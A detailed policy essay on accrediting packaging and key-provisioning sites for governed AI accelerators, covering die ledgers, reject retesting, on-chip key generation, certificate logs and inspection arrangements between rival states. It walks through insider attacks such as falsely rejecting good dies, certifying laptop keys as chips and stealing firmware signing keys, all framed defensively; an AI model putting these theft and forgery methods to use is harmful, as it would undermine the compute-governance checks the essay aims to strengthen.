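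**A missing reject.** Suppose the witness finds only 299 rejected dies. The missing one may have broken during sawing, in which case the plant should have the pieces and a machine log of the fault. If it has neither, what the die could become depends on why it failed:

- A completely dead die cannot run AI models, but someone could study its circuits or use it to hide the theft of a good one.
- A partly working die might become an unrecorded accelerator with lower performance. Designers routinely switch off faulty sections of large processors and sell the rest as a cheaper product.
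- A good die that an insider had falsely reported as a failure could become a full-performance accelerator.

A thief would still need an interposer, a substrate, memory and a packaging line to use the die, so the parts inventory provides a second check. If the plant received 9,700 memory stacks and recorded using 9,600, it should have 100 left. If it has only 92, someone may have built an extra package.

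Scrapped packages need the same care, because they may lack only one good connection to be a working accelerator. A white paper from an anti-counterfeiting task force at the SIA, the US chip industry's trade association, describes how dealers took used components from scrapped circuit boards, refurbished them and marked them as new. A failed accelerator could likewise return as a genuine-looking product unless someone destroys the package itself, not just the label.

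Suppose an insider falsely rejects 20 good dies, planning to remove them later, so that a lot has 300 rejects instead of 280. The reject rate would be 20% instead of 18.7%. Even if dies failed independently, the number of rejects in such a lot would typically vary by about 15 by chance, so an extra 20 would not look suspicious.

An auditor could send some rejects to another site for a second test before the plant destroys them. If the auditor picks 30 of the 300 at random, the chance of including at least one of the 20 good dies is about 89%. The check is cheap because the dies are already scrap. But it works only while the false rejects are still in storage, so the auditor should choose the sample as soon as wafer test ends. An honest site will also have some dies that fail once and pass later, so finding one such die justifies checking the test logs but doesn't prove theft.

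### What DMEA accreditation would add

DMEA accreditation already covers many of the people and custody controls in the table. For example, a certificate that DMEA (2018) issued to BAE Systems covers packaging and assembly, testing and three other services under one site code, and came up for renewal after two years.

DMEA's public criteria do not mention matching every die's identity across several companies, X-raying packages or retesting rejects. These checks would have to go into an overlay like the one Coleman's panel proposed. The overlay might also build on JA6801/3, a separate hardware-assurance standard for packaging and test that appears in a list of standards on a NIST website.

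SkyWater's Florida plant is the accredited site most similar to those that AI chips need. DMEA accredited its advanced packaging operation in May 2024, according to SkyWater (2024). SkyWater is developing packaging methods there, including silicon interposers and direct die-to-die bonding. This shows that an accredited site can work on advanced packaging, but SkyWater would have to do much more than develop these methods to package hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year.

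Amkor's Arizona site would be a more useful test because it is designed for commercial volumes. It is also US-owned and in the US, so it avoids the main obstacle facing Taiwanese companies, whose plants do not meet the program's Five Eyes rule. The campus could eventually employ more than 3,500 people, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMKR Stock Gains After-Hours*. Clearing all of them would be slow, and the requirement would exclude many foreign specialists. DMEA could instead accredit a separate area of the plant, but a large customer's processors might need so much of the equipment that the secure area would take up most of the factory.

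A packaging plant does not become a trusted supplier just by being in Arizona. Glum likewise argues that making chips on US soil does not by itself guarantee trust. A chip designer that wants accredited packaging and assembly would have to request it and pay for it, and most commercial customers currently have no reason to.

### What SHIP delivered

The Defense Department has also tried to get advanced packaging from commercial plants without relying on accreditation. Its State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) program pays Intel and the radio-chip company Qorvo to build multi-die packages for military systems. The department's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), says the program is meant to supply small orders of many different parts through standard commercial production.

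The first two prototypes went to BAE Systems in April 2023 (National Security Technology Accelerator, 2023). Intel's package, MCP-1, combines a programmable chip with converters that turn radio signals into digital data and back. Intel says it delivered the prototype six quarters ahead of schedule. Qorvo's module replaces an older design and comes from its site in Richardson, Texas, according to HSToday's *Department of Defense Celebrates Advancements in Microelectronics Packaging Capabilities*.

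MCP-1 is a useful precedent for AI chips because Intel combined its own silicon with dies designed by other companies. Poonjolai and colleagues report no failures in durability tests that exposed EMIB test packages to heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes, with 240 units from three production lots in each test. They then tested at least 135 MCP-1 units for each type of stress, and none failed.

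These results are good evidence that the packages will last, but they do not show whether anyone could tamper with one unnoticed, because a package with a substituted die could pass every durability test. According to the same paper, the program had only started its work on quantifiable assurance. The program planned to identify threats of malicious changes and theft, then compare them with Intel's existing safeguards. Neither the paper nor the announcements report a test in which someone planted a false part to see whether the line would detect it.

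SHIP's later work has focused on wider access. OUSD(R&E) lists two follow-on efforts, STAMP and STEAM PIPE, for bringing more advanced packages into defense systems. Intel (2026) says its Secure Enclave program also builds on SHIP and will enable secure production at scale.

Among the SHIP sites, Intel's is a more realistic candidate for packaging AI chips than Qorvo's. Intel uses EMIB in its commercial products, while Qorvo's site makes radio modules, which are very different from AI accelerators. Analysts cited by UDN expect Intel's newer version of EMIB to reach the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, compared with about 130,000 for TSMC at the end of 2026. That could support a substantial AI product, but not the whole market. The estimate is for Intel's packaging in general, not specifically its SHIP work in the United States.

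Moving an accelerator from CoWoS to EMIB would require the designer to change the package and probably parts of the dies, so Intel could not take over a finished NVIDIA design at short notice. SHIP has shown that a commercial line can build advanced packages for a defense customer, but not that the same line can apply strict custody controls to AI chips in large numbers.

### When the dies come from an unaccredited foundry

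The leading AI processors come from foundries outside the accredited network, so the most practical proposal is to start accreditation at the packaging plant. Supporters could note that the panel rated the risk much lower at wafer fabrication than at packaging. They could also argue that a stolen die is hard to use without advanced packaging and memory.

But if the foundry has built an altered circuit, the packaging plant will mount it as instructed. All 1,500 dies recorded in the ledger could contain the same hidden change, and the records would still match. Final test would probably miss a change that stays inactive, and installing the keys at an accredited site would not repair a weakened root of trust.

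Surplus wafers create a different gap. If the foundry secretly made a 26th wafer and sent it elsewhere, the accredited plant's ledger for the other 25 would still balance. At the same 80% pass rate, the extra wafer would provide 48 good dies. Using them would require 384 memory stacks, 48 matching interposers and a plant able to assemble them. Few companies can do this assembly today, but that barrier will weaken as SPIL, Powertech and others add capacity.

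An accredited packaging plant could reduce both risks if it also helped inspect the foundry's work. It could choose dies at random from the incoming wafers and send them to a laboratory for imaging. Even a small sample could reveal a change to the masks if the imaging were good enough. Sampling at this stage would use up a few bare dies instead of complete accelerators, and the identity checks during mounting would make it hard to substitute other dies afterward. To detect surplus wafers, the accreditor would still need the foundry's raw machine logs. Dies that stay inert until an authorized site activates them would also help, but only if the foundry had built the activation circuit correctly.

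How well this works would depend on who packages the chips. In Taiwan, TSMC often makes the dies, tests the wafers and packages the result, so most of the ledger's records come from one company. An outside packager provides an independent count. TSMC originally described Amkor's Arizona plant as a supplier of complete packaging and test services, possibly including CoWoS. Under that arrangement, Amkor would receive the wafers, see the rejects and be able to check the map itself. Under the division of work reported since, TSMC would mount the dies before Amkor received anything. Amkor could count the assemblies that arrived, but it could not tell whether the 300 rejects had been destroyed.

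## Accrediting the sites that install keys and firmware

A finished package has no identity until a site installs its keys and firmware, and Coleman's panel rated the risk to integrity at this stage as high. The die ledger that protects a packaging plant is of limited use here, because someone can copy a key without any die going missing.

### From blank chip to working identity

Designers arrange the work differently, but a station that provisions governed chips would have to do roughly the following:

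1. Create or inject the identity key. Either the chip generates a private key and its matching public key, or a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that stores and uses keys, generates them and sends them to the chip.
2. Record the public half. The station reads the public key from the chip and stores it with the package's serial number and the identities of the dies inside.
3. Issue a certificate. The station asks the chip to sign a fresh random number, which proves that the chip holds the matching private key. An issuing server then signs a statement that links the public key to the serial number.
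4. Load signed firmware. A blank chip may still accept any code, so the station checks the designer's signature itself.
5. Set the permanent fuses, which are tiny links that can change only once. They fix which public keys the chip will use to check firmware and licenses. They can also record the oldest firmware version it will run, so that the owner cannot reinstall one with a known flaw.
6. Close test access. Factory test connections can reach deep into a chip. The station disables them permanently or locks them with another key, which lets the designer reopen a returned chip to find a fault.
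7. Confirm the final state. The station restarts the chip and requests a signed report on its firmware, fuses and test access. It also tries things that should fail, such as loading unsigned code or a license signed with the wrong key.

An engineering sample is a chip that skipped steps 5 and 6. A subtler risk is that a dishonest operator sets the fuses at step 5 to accept its own license key. Step 7 would expose this only if someone other than the operator controls the check.

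The period between steps 1 and 6 is also risky because the chip already holds its private key while the test connections are still open. The designer should make sure those connections cannot reach the key store.

### Who generates the key

Injection is fast, and engineers can test an HSM's random numbers thoroughly before production starts, but the private key exists outside the chip, if only briefly. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a cryptocurrency research group, rejects injection because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. An accredited site could reduce this risk by using HSMs that never release a key in readable form. The auditor would then have to trust the HSM's settings and everyone authorized to change them.

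On-chip generation uses a true random number generator, a circuit that turns electrical noise into a key. Flashbots suggests a key store that only this circuit can write to. The site sees only the public key. A chip can also derive a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that no factory can reproduce. Flashbots favors using both methods, so that an attacker would have to compromise two keys.

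Flashbots also proposes waiting to generate the key until the chip reaches its operator, so that nobody who handled the chip earlier could have copied it. This works when the operator wants a secure chip, but the operator of a governed chip may be the attacker, so its key must be generated and certified before delivery.

Estonia's national ID card shows that both methods can fail. Holders use the card to sign legally binding documents, and the rules required each card to generate its own keys. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found that the manufacturer, Gemalto, had sometimes generated keys outside the chip. In several cases it had loaded the same private key into different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other. An expert told the newspaper Postimees that Gemalto had probably wanted to save time, because a card could take minutes or longer to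 generate a key.

The other failure was in the chip. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that the card's own procedure for generating keys for RSA, a common signature method, had a vulnerability. The company estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. Engineers instead updated them to use elliptic curve cryptography, which the chips already supported.

On-chip generation is still better for a governed AI chip because it leaves the site with no private keys to steal. Elliptic curve keys also give designers little reason to take shortcuts in key generation, because each private key is essentially a random number within a set range, which a modern chip can generate in a fraction of a second. But a flaw in the generator would affect every chip of that design, so an independent laboratory should test it before production. Designers should also include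 a second signature method, since Estonia could repair its cards only because they had one.

### How one false certificate defeats a verifier

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether accelerator 0417 is still in Texas. A landmark server sends it a fresh challenge and receives a signature and a certificate in return. The server then checks two things:

- whether the designer's issuing key signed the certificate, which links a public key to accelerator 0417;
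- whether that public key verifies the signature on the challenge.

Both checks are calculations on numbers received over the internet, so they don't directly test the chip. If an insider generates a key pair on a laptop in Texas and gets the issuing server to certify it as belonging to 0417, the laptop will pass both checks, wherever the real accelerator is. Even if the regulator could find the accelerator, imaging it would not expose the fraud, because its circuit may have no faults and its private key may never have been copied.

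This certificate hides one accelerator. An insider who obtained a certificate for a new issuing key could do far more damage by certifying any number of laptops.

### Controls on issuing certificates

The root key is at the top of this chain of signatures. Its holder can keep it in an offline hardware security module (HSM) and use it a few times a year to certify issuing keys. If each issuing key is valid for only one site and a few months, someone who steals one can forge identities only for that site and period. Governments may disagree about who should hold the root key, but the technical arrangement is the same whoever holds it.

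The mobile phone industry already ties chip certificates to site audits. *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023), published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, sets out rules for factories that make SIMs and eSIM chips. A site must pass its audit before it can apply for a certificate under one of GSMA's root certificates. eSIM manufacturers use this certificate to issue one for each chip, according to GSMA correspondence published by the research company Security Explorations.

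Splitting authority prevents any one person from using an issuing key alone. If each employee had a 1% chance of being corrupt and two had to approve each batch, the chance that both were corrupt would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the two are independent, and colleagues on the same night shift might not be. Dividing authority between companies would be safer. For example, the provisioning site could submit the public key, and the designer's server could sign it only after the packaging plant had separately reported that the package passed final test.

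An HSM can also limit the number of certificates it signs for each lot of chips. The site would need a few spare certificates because some attempts fail midway, and a dishonest employee could use any left over.

A public log makes secret certificates much less useful. Every new certificate goes into a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being noticed, and verifiers reject any certificate missing from it. Web browsers use similar logs to check website certificates. An outsider could search the log for two certificates with the same serial number, which would expose the laptop posing as 0417. This kind of scrutiny has worked before, when Parsovs discovered the Estonian flaws by analyzing certificates from a public repository. Chip designers may object that a log would show competitors how many accelerators they make.

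Once someone finds a bad certificate, the issuer can revoke it by adding it to a list of certificates that verifiers must refuse. Location checks already happen online, so the server can consult the latest list every time. Revoking ten certificates is easy, but if a whole production run had weak keys, the regulator would have to choose between declaring thousands of working accelerators noncompliant and accepting reports it could no longer trust.

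### Ten certificates too many

The packaging plant's ledger shows that 1,200 packages entered final test and 1,180 passed. Suppose the plant provisions the packages on the same test floor, and the issuing server recorded 1,190 certificates for the lot. By subtracting, the auditor can tell that the server issued ten certificates too many, but can't identify the extra ones.

To find them, the auditor takes each certificate and looks for its serial number and public key in the provisioning station's log, then for the same package in the shipping record. The result might look like this:

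| Certificates | What the auditor finds | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1,180 | One current certificate for each package shipped | Challenge the packages to confirm the match |
| 6 | Packages that received certificates and then failed a later test | Revoke the certificates; find all six packages among the 20 destroyed |
| 3 | Earlier certificates for packages that lost power and generated new keys | Revoke the certificates; check the station log for the interruptions |
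| 1 | No package and no entry in the station log | Revoke the certificate; find out who approved it and whether anyone has used it |

Nine of the ten extra certificates have innocent explanations, but the designer should revoke all ten. Anyone who has the matching private key can use a spare certificate, and a failed package that escaped destruction would have both. The tenth, the orphan certificate, needs an investigation. The location servers' records, if kept, may show whether a device has already used it to answer a challenge, and roughly where that device was.

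The numbers of certificates and packages could match, at 1,180 each, even if someone had copied a private key and could use it to make a second device impersonate one of the packages. They would also match if an insider had certified ten keys from a laptop instead of the keys in ten real packages. An honest customer would notice that those packages failed their first identity check, but a customer who had paid for the swap would not report it.

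The auditor can catch the swap by challenging packages before shipment. If the auditor challenges 100 of the 1,180 at random, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about 59%. Unlike imaging, each check takes seconds and does no damage, so the auditor might as well challenge all 1,180. Copied keys would pass this test because the real chip holds the right key too.

A factory can also create duplicates by reusing data from rejected chips to avoid waste. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. Yongin si Republic of Korea* (2025) describes a production chain in which Samsung passes customers' data to a subcontractor, which personalizes chips (the SIM industry's term for provisioning) while they are still on the wafer. Samsung's systems also control how the subcontractor reuses data from rejected dies, and according to the certificate, a failure in those systems "could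 result in duplicate production." If a rejected die kept its data and left the factory, it would have the same identity as the good chip that received the reused data, yet the number of device certificates would still match the number of good chips. Generating the private key on the chip prevents this because the factory has no key to reuse.

**Weak keys.** An auditor cannot detect a poor random number generator from the count either, but may be able to from the list of public keys. If a generator can produce only K different keys, n chips will have about n² / (2K) pairs with matching keys. With a million chips and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible keys, an auditor should find roughly 116 pairs. With 2^64 possible keys, there would almost certainly be none, though a well-funded attacker might still be able to search them all. There would also be no duplicates if a trojan generated the keys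 from a secret the attacker knew.

Finally, the auditor can match only certificates in the records. A thief with a stolen issuing key could sign extra certificates on another computer, and the server's total would stay at 1,190. The public log helps because verifiers would reject certificates that never appeared in it.

### SIM, smart card and payment card sites

GSMA's scheme is the closest commercial precedent. Its *SAS-UP Scope Definitions* (2023) lists four activities for which a site can be certified: generating the data for personalization, personalizing the chips, managing the keys and certificates used for issuing, and packaging the chips afterward. Two auditors from different companies visit the site, review documents, interview staff and test important controls. They may also send trial data through the site's systems and examine the output. A first full certificate normally lasts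 one year, and a renewal lasts two.

New sites can start with a nine-month provisional certificate, but must first run a trial batch, which in mass production normally means thousands of chips. To get full certification, they must complete at least six weeks of continuous live production and pass another audit. This would suit a new provisioning site for AI chips, which could get approval before its first large order but would have to qualify for full certification soon afterward.

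GSMA's *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)* list, which appears to date from early 2024, names 67 accredited sites. About a quarter are in mainland China, so the scheme evidently has no equivalent of DMEA's Five Eyes rule. Seventeen of the 67 certificates rested on a remote audit or a temporary extension, both of which GSMA allowed under its *SAS-UP Covid-19 Methodology Variations* (2023). A remote audit may be adequate for checking documents but is a poor way to find an unlisted door or an extra computer.

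The list includes ASE, Amkor and SPIL, which also do advanced packaging. According to GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Siliconware Precision Industries Co. Ltd. Taichung Taiwan 1026* (2024), SPIL's plant hosts computers that a single customer supplies and manages. The customer encrypts the data at its own site, and the data stays encrypted until a loader in the chip writes it into place. SPIL runs the tester but cannot read the data.

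This is good evidence that a commercial packager can provision chips without seeing its customer's secrets. But the auditors of SPIL's plant did not examine how the customer handles keys. The plant's certificate depends on a separate certificate for Qualcomm's site in San Diego, which generates the data and controls the process. ASE's plant in Kaohsiung likewise depended on an NXP site in Hamburg, according to GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate ASE Inc. Kaohsiung Taiwan 0326* (2024). An accreditor of governed chips would therefore have to inspect the designer's key servers as well as the factory.

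There is little public evidence of how well the audits work. Each report goes to the site, which can show it to customers, and to GSMA, which may share it with other auditors. Outsiders cannot tell how often auditors find serious faults, let alone how many they miss.

**Common Criteria**, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, also allows the sites that develop and make them to be certified separately. *Site certification*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), explains that the results are meant to be reused, so that evaluators do not have to assess the same factory again for every product made there. Other countries do not automatically recognize a site certificate. The body certifying the product decides case by case whether to accept the site evaluation.

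BSI lists ten site certificates issued between January and April 2025 but gives no total for the scheme. Two of them cover several TSMC fabs. Another covers receiving, grinding, sawing, testing, storing and shipping wafers and chips at three Amkor sites in Taiwan, along with some early personalization if the customer wants it (BSI, 2025). Amkor's certificate runs for 26 months, and one for a German smart card factory ran for almost as long (BSI, 2024). These certificates would give an accreditor a useful starting point, but evaluators wrote them for products whose owners want protection.

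Certification did not prevent Estonia's problems. According to the University of Tartu, Parsovs said that the security certification of the ID card platforms had been "just a formality" that let the companies involved introduce new cards quickly while security flaws went unnoticed. Auditors of a governed chip should therefore inspect the keys and certificates a site produces, as Parsovs did, as well as its procedures.

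Card networks like Visa and Mastercard require the factories that personalize cards to follow physical and logical security rules published by the PCI Security Standards Council. In a comment on Schneier's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, a reader who works with payment cards describes an HSM generating the keys and writing them to the cards. One comment is weak evidence of general practice. Injecting keys this way makes more sense for a bank than for a regulator, because the bank also checks the card's transactions and often pays for fraud, and cardholders complain about purchases they did not make. No one would get a bill that revealed a copied accelerator key. The payment rules are therefore more useful as a guide to securing a room full of HSMs than as evidence that injection would be safe for governed chips.

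### Provisioning at a few separate sites

Designers could leave packaging to commercial plants and send the finished packages to a few accredited sites that install the keys and firmware. The military GPS receiver is a partial precedent, since its designers planned to load the sensitive functions after manufacture. Dividing the work between sites also has a precedent, as GSMA separately certifies each step of a two-step personalization process.

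The number of stations is unlikely to be an obstacle. If a designer sold a million accelerators a year and each took ten minutes to provision, the work would take about 167,000 hours, which 21 stations could handle if each ran 8,000 hours a year. A site of that size would need far fewer cleared employees than a packaging plant, and auditors could watch it much more closely. It would also give the designer an independent count. If the packaging plant reported sending 1,180 packages, the designer could compare that figure with the number the provisioning site reported receiving.

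DMEA would need to write a new service category for these sites. It could borrow from GSMA's *SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023), which has chapters on certificate and key management, sensitive data, production and two-step personalization. It would also have to add the checks that matter when the buyer may be the attacker, such as a public certificate log and challenges to every finished chip.

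The hardest technical problem is recognizing a genuine chip that has no identity yet. The provisioning site could mistakenly certify a counterfeit or a real die stolen from the scrap room. It could read the die's serial number, but a counterfeit can copy one. It could also time the chip on a large calculation that only a real accelerator could finish quickly, but a stolen die would pass. A more reliable method is for the wafer test site to install a temporary key in each good die, which the provisioning site checks and then replaces. The wafer test site would then be responsible for a secret again, so accreditors would have to inspect it too.

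Chips would also travel from the packaging plant with their test access open, so someone on the way could plant code in writable memory or set a fuse early. The provisioning site should therefore check that every fuse is still blank and erase any memory it can. SPIL's arrangement avoids the extra journey by putting the customer's equipment inside the packaging plant, but it leaves the plant's staff in charge of the testers and removes the independent count. A separate site seems better for governed chips if the designer can make them inert until they arrive.

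Neither arrangement can repair a root of trust that the foundry has weakened, or protect the designer's firmware signing key. Accelerators need firmware updates for years after delivery, and anyone who obtained that key could sign an update that makes the meter undercount. Every chip of that model would accept the update, including those that were provisioned correctly.

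## Who would have to trust the accreditor

An accredited packaging plant and provisioning site could keep careful records of every chip they handled. To rely on a location report from an accelerator abroad, a regulator would still have to trust the people who inspected those sites and assume that nobody has altered the chip since.

### Four premises

The argument for accreditation has four premises:

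1. The site follows the approved process.
2. The assessor would notice if it did not.
3. The chip stays unaltered after shipment.
4. The party relying on the chip believes the assessor.

If all four hold, and the approved process covers every step that matters, that party can reasonably accept what the chip reports. The process would not cover every such step if the foundry were unaccredited.

Accreditation most strongly supports the first premise. Clearances, custody rules and annual reviews set requirements for staff and give the site something to lose if staff ignore them. But assessors visit only occasionally, and a site may cut corners between visits, as Estonia's ID card manufacturer did with key generation. A packaging plant with a long queue of accelerators would be tempted to do the same whenever a security check slowed the line.

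There is less evidence for the second premise, because neither GSMA's audits nor the RAMP pilot produced a public detection rate. An accreditor could produce better evidence by planting faults itself, such as hiding a good die among the rejects or requesting a certificate for a chip that does not exist, and seeing whether anyone objected. If the site and its auditors caught 45 of 50 planted faults, outsiders would at least have a detection rate for the kinds of fault the accreditor had thought of.

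The assessor's honesty matters only when a site departs from the accredited process. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a site departs from the process in a way that weakens its chips, and the assessor catches 60% of such departures. The chance of an undetected departure is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. This calculation assumes that the assessor wants to find and report the fault. If the government that runs the accreditor ordered the departure, the assessor would probably stay silent, and the chance would remain at 5%.

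Accreditation cannot support the third premise, because a factory's controls end when the chip leaves. It can only give later inspectors a reliable record of what the chip was like at that point. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who relies on the chip and what they fear.

### A buyer, an exporter and two rivals

| Premise | Government buying for itself | Government controlling exports | Rival states checking an agreement |
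|---|---|---|---|
| The site follows the process | Clearances and custody rules help | They help, but a buyer may bribe staff | A government may order its own site to depart from the process |
| The assessor would notice | The assessor wants to find faults | The assessor wants to find faults | The assessor may find faults and hide them |
| The chip stays unaltered | The owner protects it | The owner may attack it for years | The owner may attack it with its government's help |
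| The relying party believes the assessor | Yes, both serve the same government | The exporting government does, but foreign customers may not | Not without its own inspectors or tests |

The Defense Department's own purchases are the easiest case, because the department is both the customer and the accreditor. The main dangers are careless staff and foreign agents, which DMEA's methods address.

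For exports, the US Commerce Department would rely on the chip, and it could accept DMEA's findings if the two agreed on criteria. Accreditation would help investigators narrow down where a key was copied. Suppose accelerator 0417 answers location checks from an approved site in Malaysia, but investigators find the chip itself in China. If the provisioning site has good records and never handled a private key, they can largely rule out that the key was copied at the factory and concentrate on the buyer. But most smugglers have no need to steal keys while they can still ship untracked chips, so accreditation becomes more valuable once location checks are common enough to be worth cheating.

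Rival states are a much harder case. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state showing its compliance the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. Under some agreements each state is both. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computation used to train AI models, and each installed chips with meters. China would worry that American chips contained a hidden way to spy on it or shut the chips down, and that the United States had made chips with weak meters for its own laboratories. American officials would have the same fears about Chinese chips.

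A DMEA certificate would not settle either of China's concerns. A security clearance is evidence that an employee will keep American secrets, so it may make the site less trustworthy to Beijing. Harack and colleagues also find that controls on people are hard for one state to verify in another. A government could keep witnesses away from foreign interviewers, or staff the site only with people it trusted to stay quiet. The evidence about people that makes accreditation useful to the Defense Department therefore has little value to a rival.

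### How governed-chip proposals treat manufacture

Proposals for governed chips tend to focus on what happens after delivery. The 2024 CNAS study *Secure, Governable Chips* mainly addresses attacks on a working mechanism. According to Ansari, the study estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. An accreditor would therefore have time to write packaging and provisioning standards before many governed chips were in use.

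The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In this design a second, secure processor sits beside the AI chip and checks whether each computation complies with agreed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an August 2024 memo, suggests several ways to protect it:

- the AI chip loads instructions only after they have passed through the secure processor;
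- several parties must sign each update to the rules;
- a mesh or radio sensor detects anyone opening the enclosure;
- the device then destroys itself, perhaps with a small incendiary charge;
- batteries keep the sensors working during shipment.

The memo sets a very high standard. There should be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without permanently disabling the device, and every major power should be highly confident that none of the others can break the rules. Yet a footnote leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope, including factory inspections and the tracking of components between factories.

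A short technical memo can reasonably leave out this part of the problem, but the rest isn't believable unless it is solved. Someone who assembles the enclosure could leave a sensor disconnected or install a different secure processor. Requiring several signatures prevents one party from changing the rules alone, but a processor built to ignore the rules would ignore the signatures too. The memo also says local checks could remove the need for human inspections. That may be true in data centers, but rival states would then depend even more on inspections at the factory.

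Later flexHEG work recommends building the secure processor from open-source root-of-trust designs, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Ansari considers a single enclosed processor easier to protect than thousands of small blocks spread across a chip, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. A single processor would also give an accreditor much less to inspect.

Ansari proposes a more modest standard, in which tampering need not be impossible but must leave evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A determined state could cut one of the agency's seals, but inspectors would find it broken. This standard changes the third premise from "the chip stays unaltered" to "someone would notice an alteration," which is far easier to achieve. But the relying party then depends on inspectors to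 check the chips and on at least one more factory, the one that makes the seals, which must be unable to supply the owner with spares.

Harack and colleagues look for a scheme that could work even if states use AI for highly sensitive purposes. One option combines special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers with a separate data center that both sides have verified, where they can run checks on confidential material. The verification hardware would still have to come from a factory both sides accept. But it would not need to perform like an AI processor, so the parties could probably make it on an older process and inspect it far more thoroughly than a leading accelerator.

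This seems a better starting point for rivals than trying to make every AI chip trustworthy, but it is not ready. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are the least mature.

### National, joint and party-chosen inspection

A national accreditor is the quickest to set up. DMEA already has criteria and staff, and it can refuse government work to a site that does not cooperate. Allies might accept its findings, though the Common Criteria site certificates show that acceptance is not automatic. A rival country cannot tell an honest finding from one that the accreditor's government requested.

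A joint inspectorate would put people from both sides in the factory. Ansari describes a proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, and an agreement on secure chips modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Arms control offers more direct experience of joint inspection. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, let each side keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where they could check what left without touring the production lines.

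Harack and colleagues describe ways to limit what nuclear inspectors learn, such as covering equipment or weighing and measuring an object instead of looking at it directly. Such rules can become very detailed. The verification protocol for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty runs to 500 pages. Rules for a chip plant would have to settle who may read the raw machine logs, who seals the scrap and what happens when a machine breaks down while an inspector is away.

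A handful of plants package most new AI accelerators, so a small team of inspectors could watch a large share of production. Data centers would be harder to inspect because they already contain millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues conclude that frequent full inspections of all of them would be infeasible. However, inspectors at the plants could do nothing about chips already in use.

Most of the work takes place in plants in Taiwan, which is a serious political obstacle. A joint American and Chinese inspectorate would need Taipei's consent to let officials from Beijing into Taiwan's most valuable factories. Inspectors from neutral countries might be acceptable, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust them. Anyone who can handle equipment on a provisioning line can also tamper with it, so inspectors should watch, seal and count, but not operate the machines.

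The third arrangement requires the least trust in anyone's report. The designer publishes the layout of the security hardware, and each party chooses finished parts to test in its own laboratory. Suppose a plant completes 1,000 security processors and seals them in storage. The United States and China each draw ten serial numbers at random and take those parts home. The other 980 go to data centers with both countries' seals on the boxes.

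American engineers would look for a weak meter, and Chinese engineers would look for hidden access. If one laboratory claimed to have found a change, the other could open another part from the same lot and look in the same place, which would make it hard for either side to invent a violation or deny a real one.

Random samples can still miss a few altered parts. That may be acceptable for a limit on training, because a state would need thousands of accelerators with false meters to train a large model in secret. But for espionage, one compromised processor in a ministry could be enough. The buyer can reduce that risk by choosing at random, after production is over, which parts go to sensitive sites, so that nobody at the factory knows which ones to alter.

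An open design is also not enough to verify a chip. An open-source root of trust is mainly code describing what the circuit should do. To compare it with silicon, a laboratory needs the final layout, which uses cells that foundries usually keep confidential. The parties would have to persuade a foundry to release its cells or design their own. They should also leave out cells that look alike but function differently.

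To guard against copied keys, both sides would also need to watch each chip generate its own key, and neither should control the issuing key alone.

A workable arrangement for rivals would probably combine all three approaches. The national accreditor would keep the site orderly from day to day, joint inspectors would watch the seals and the provisioning line, and each party would test parts it had chosen itself. Only this testing gives a government evidence that does not depend on what another government's staff tell it.

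### Trade secrets, espionage and the H20 dispute

Chip companies would object that inspection exposes trade secrets, and their record suggests the objection is sincere. Even the US government's own reviewers had trouble getting files in the RAMP pilot and the military GPS project, and Chinese reviewers could expect to see much less. The best reply is to put the governed functions in a separate processor and publish only that processor's design. This protects the accelerator's design, but the accelerator could still contain a circuit that bypasses the processor.

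Governments would also fear espionage by inspectors. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about visits to data centers, because a person walking through one would see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. That optimism applies less to factories, where an engineer on a packaging line could learn which machines the company uses, how many chips fail and how much each customer is ordering. Inspectors could instead stay at the gate and count what leaves, as they did under the INF Treaty. They could then check for surplus chips, but not whether the circuits were sound.

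The third objection is that governed chips could give the exporting country hidden access. China raised it in 2025 over the H20, a processor that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government restricted the chip anyway in April, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. A bill to require such functions, the Chip Security Act, had been introduced in the House that May.

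NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued that building in a kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Chinese officials may also have wanted companies to buy domestic chips, in which case no evidence from NVIDIA would have satisfied them.

Even if the question was sincere, accreditation could not have answered it, because an American agency would have been vouching for an American company to people who suspected the American government. NVIDIA also had to prove that the chip had no hidden functions. Finding one would refute its denial, but ruling them all out would mean accounting for the entire chip and the firmware it runs.

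Chinese buyers owned many H20s and could choose their own samples without asking anyone, which treaty inspectors would have to negotiate for. But the buyers had no trustworthy reference to compare the samples with. If NVIDIA had released the layout and firmware source of the root of trust, a Chinese laboratory could have checked the part that controls start-up and identity, though not the rest of the processor.

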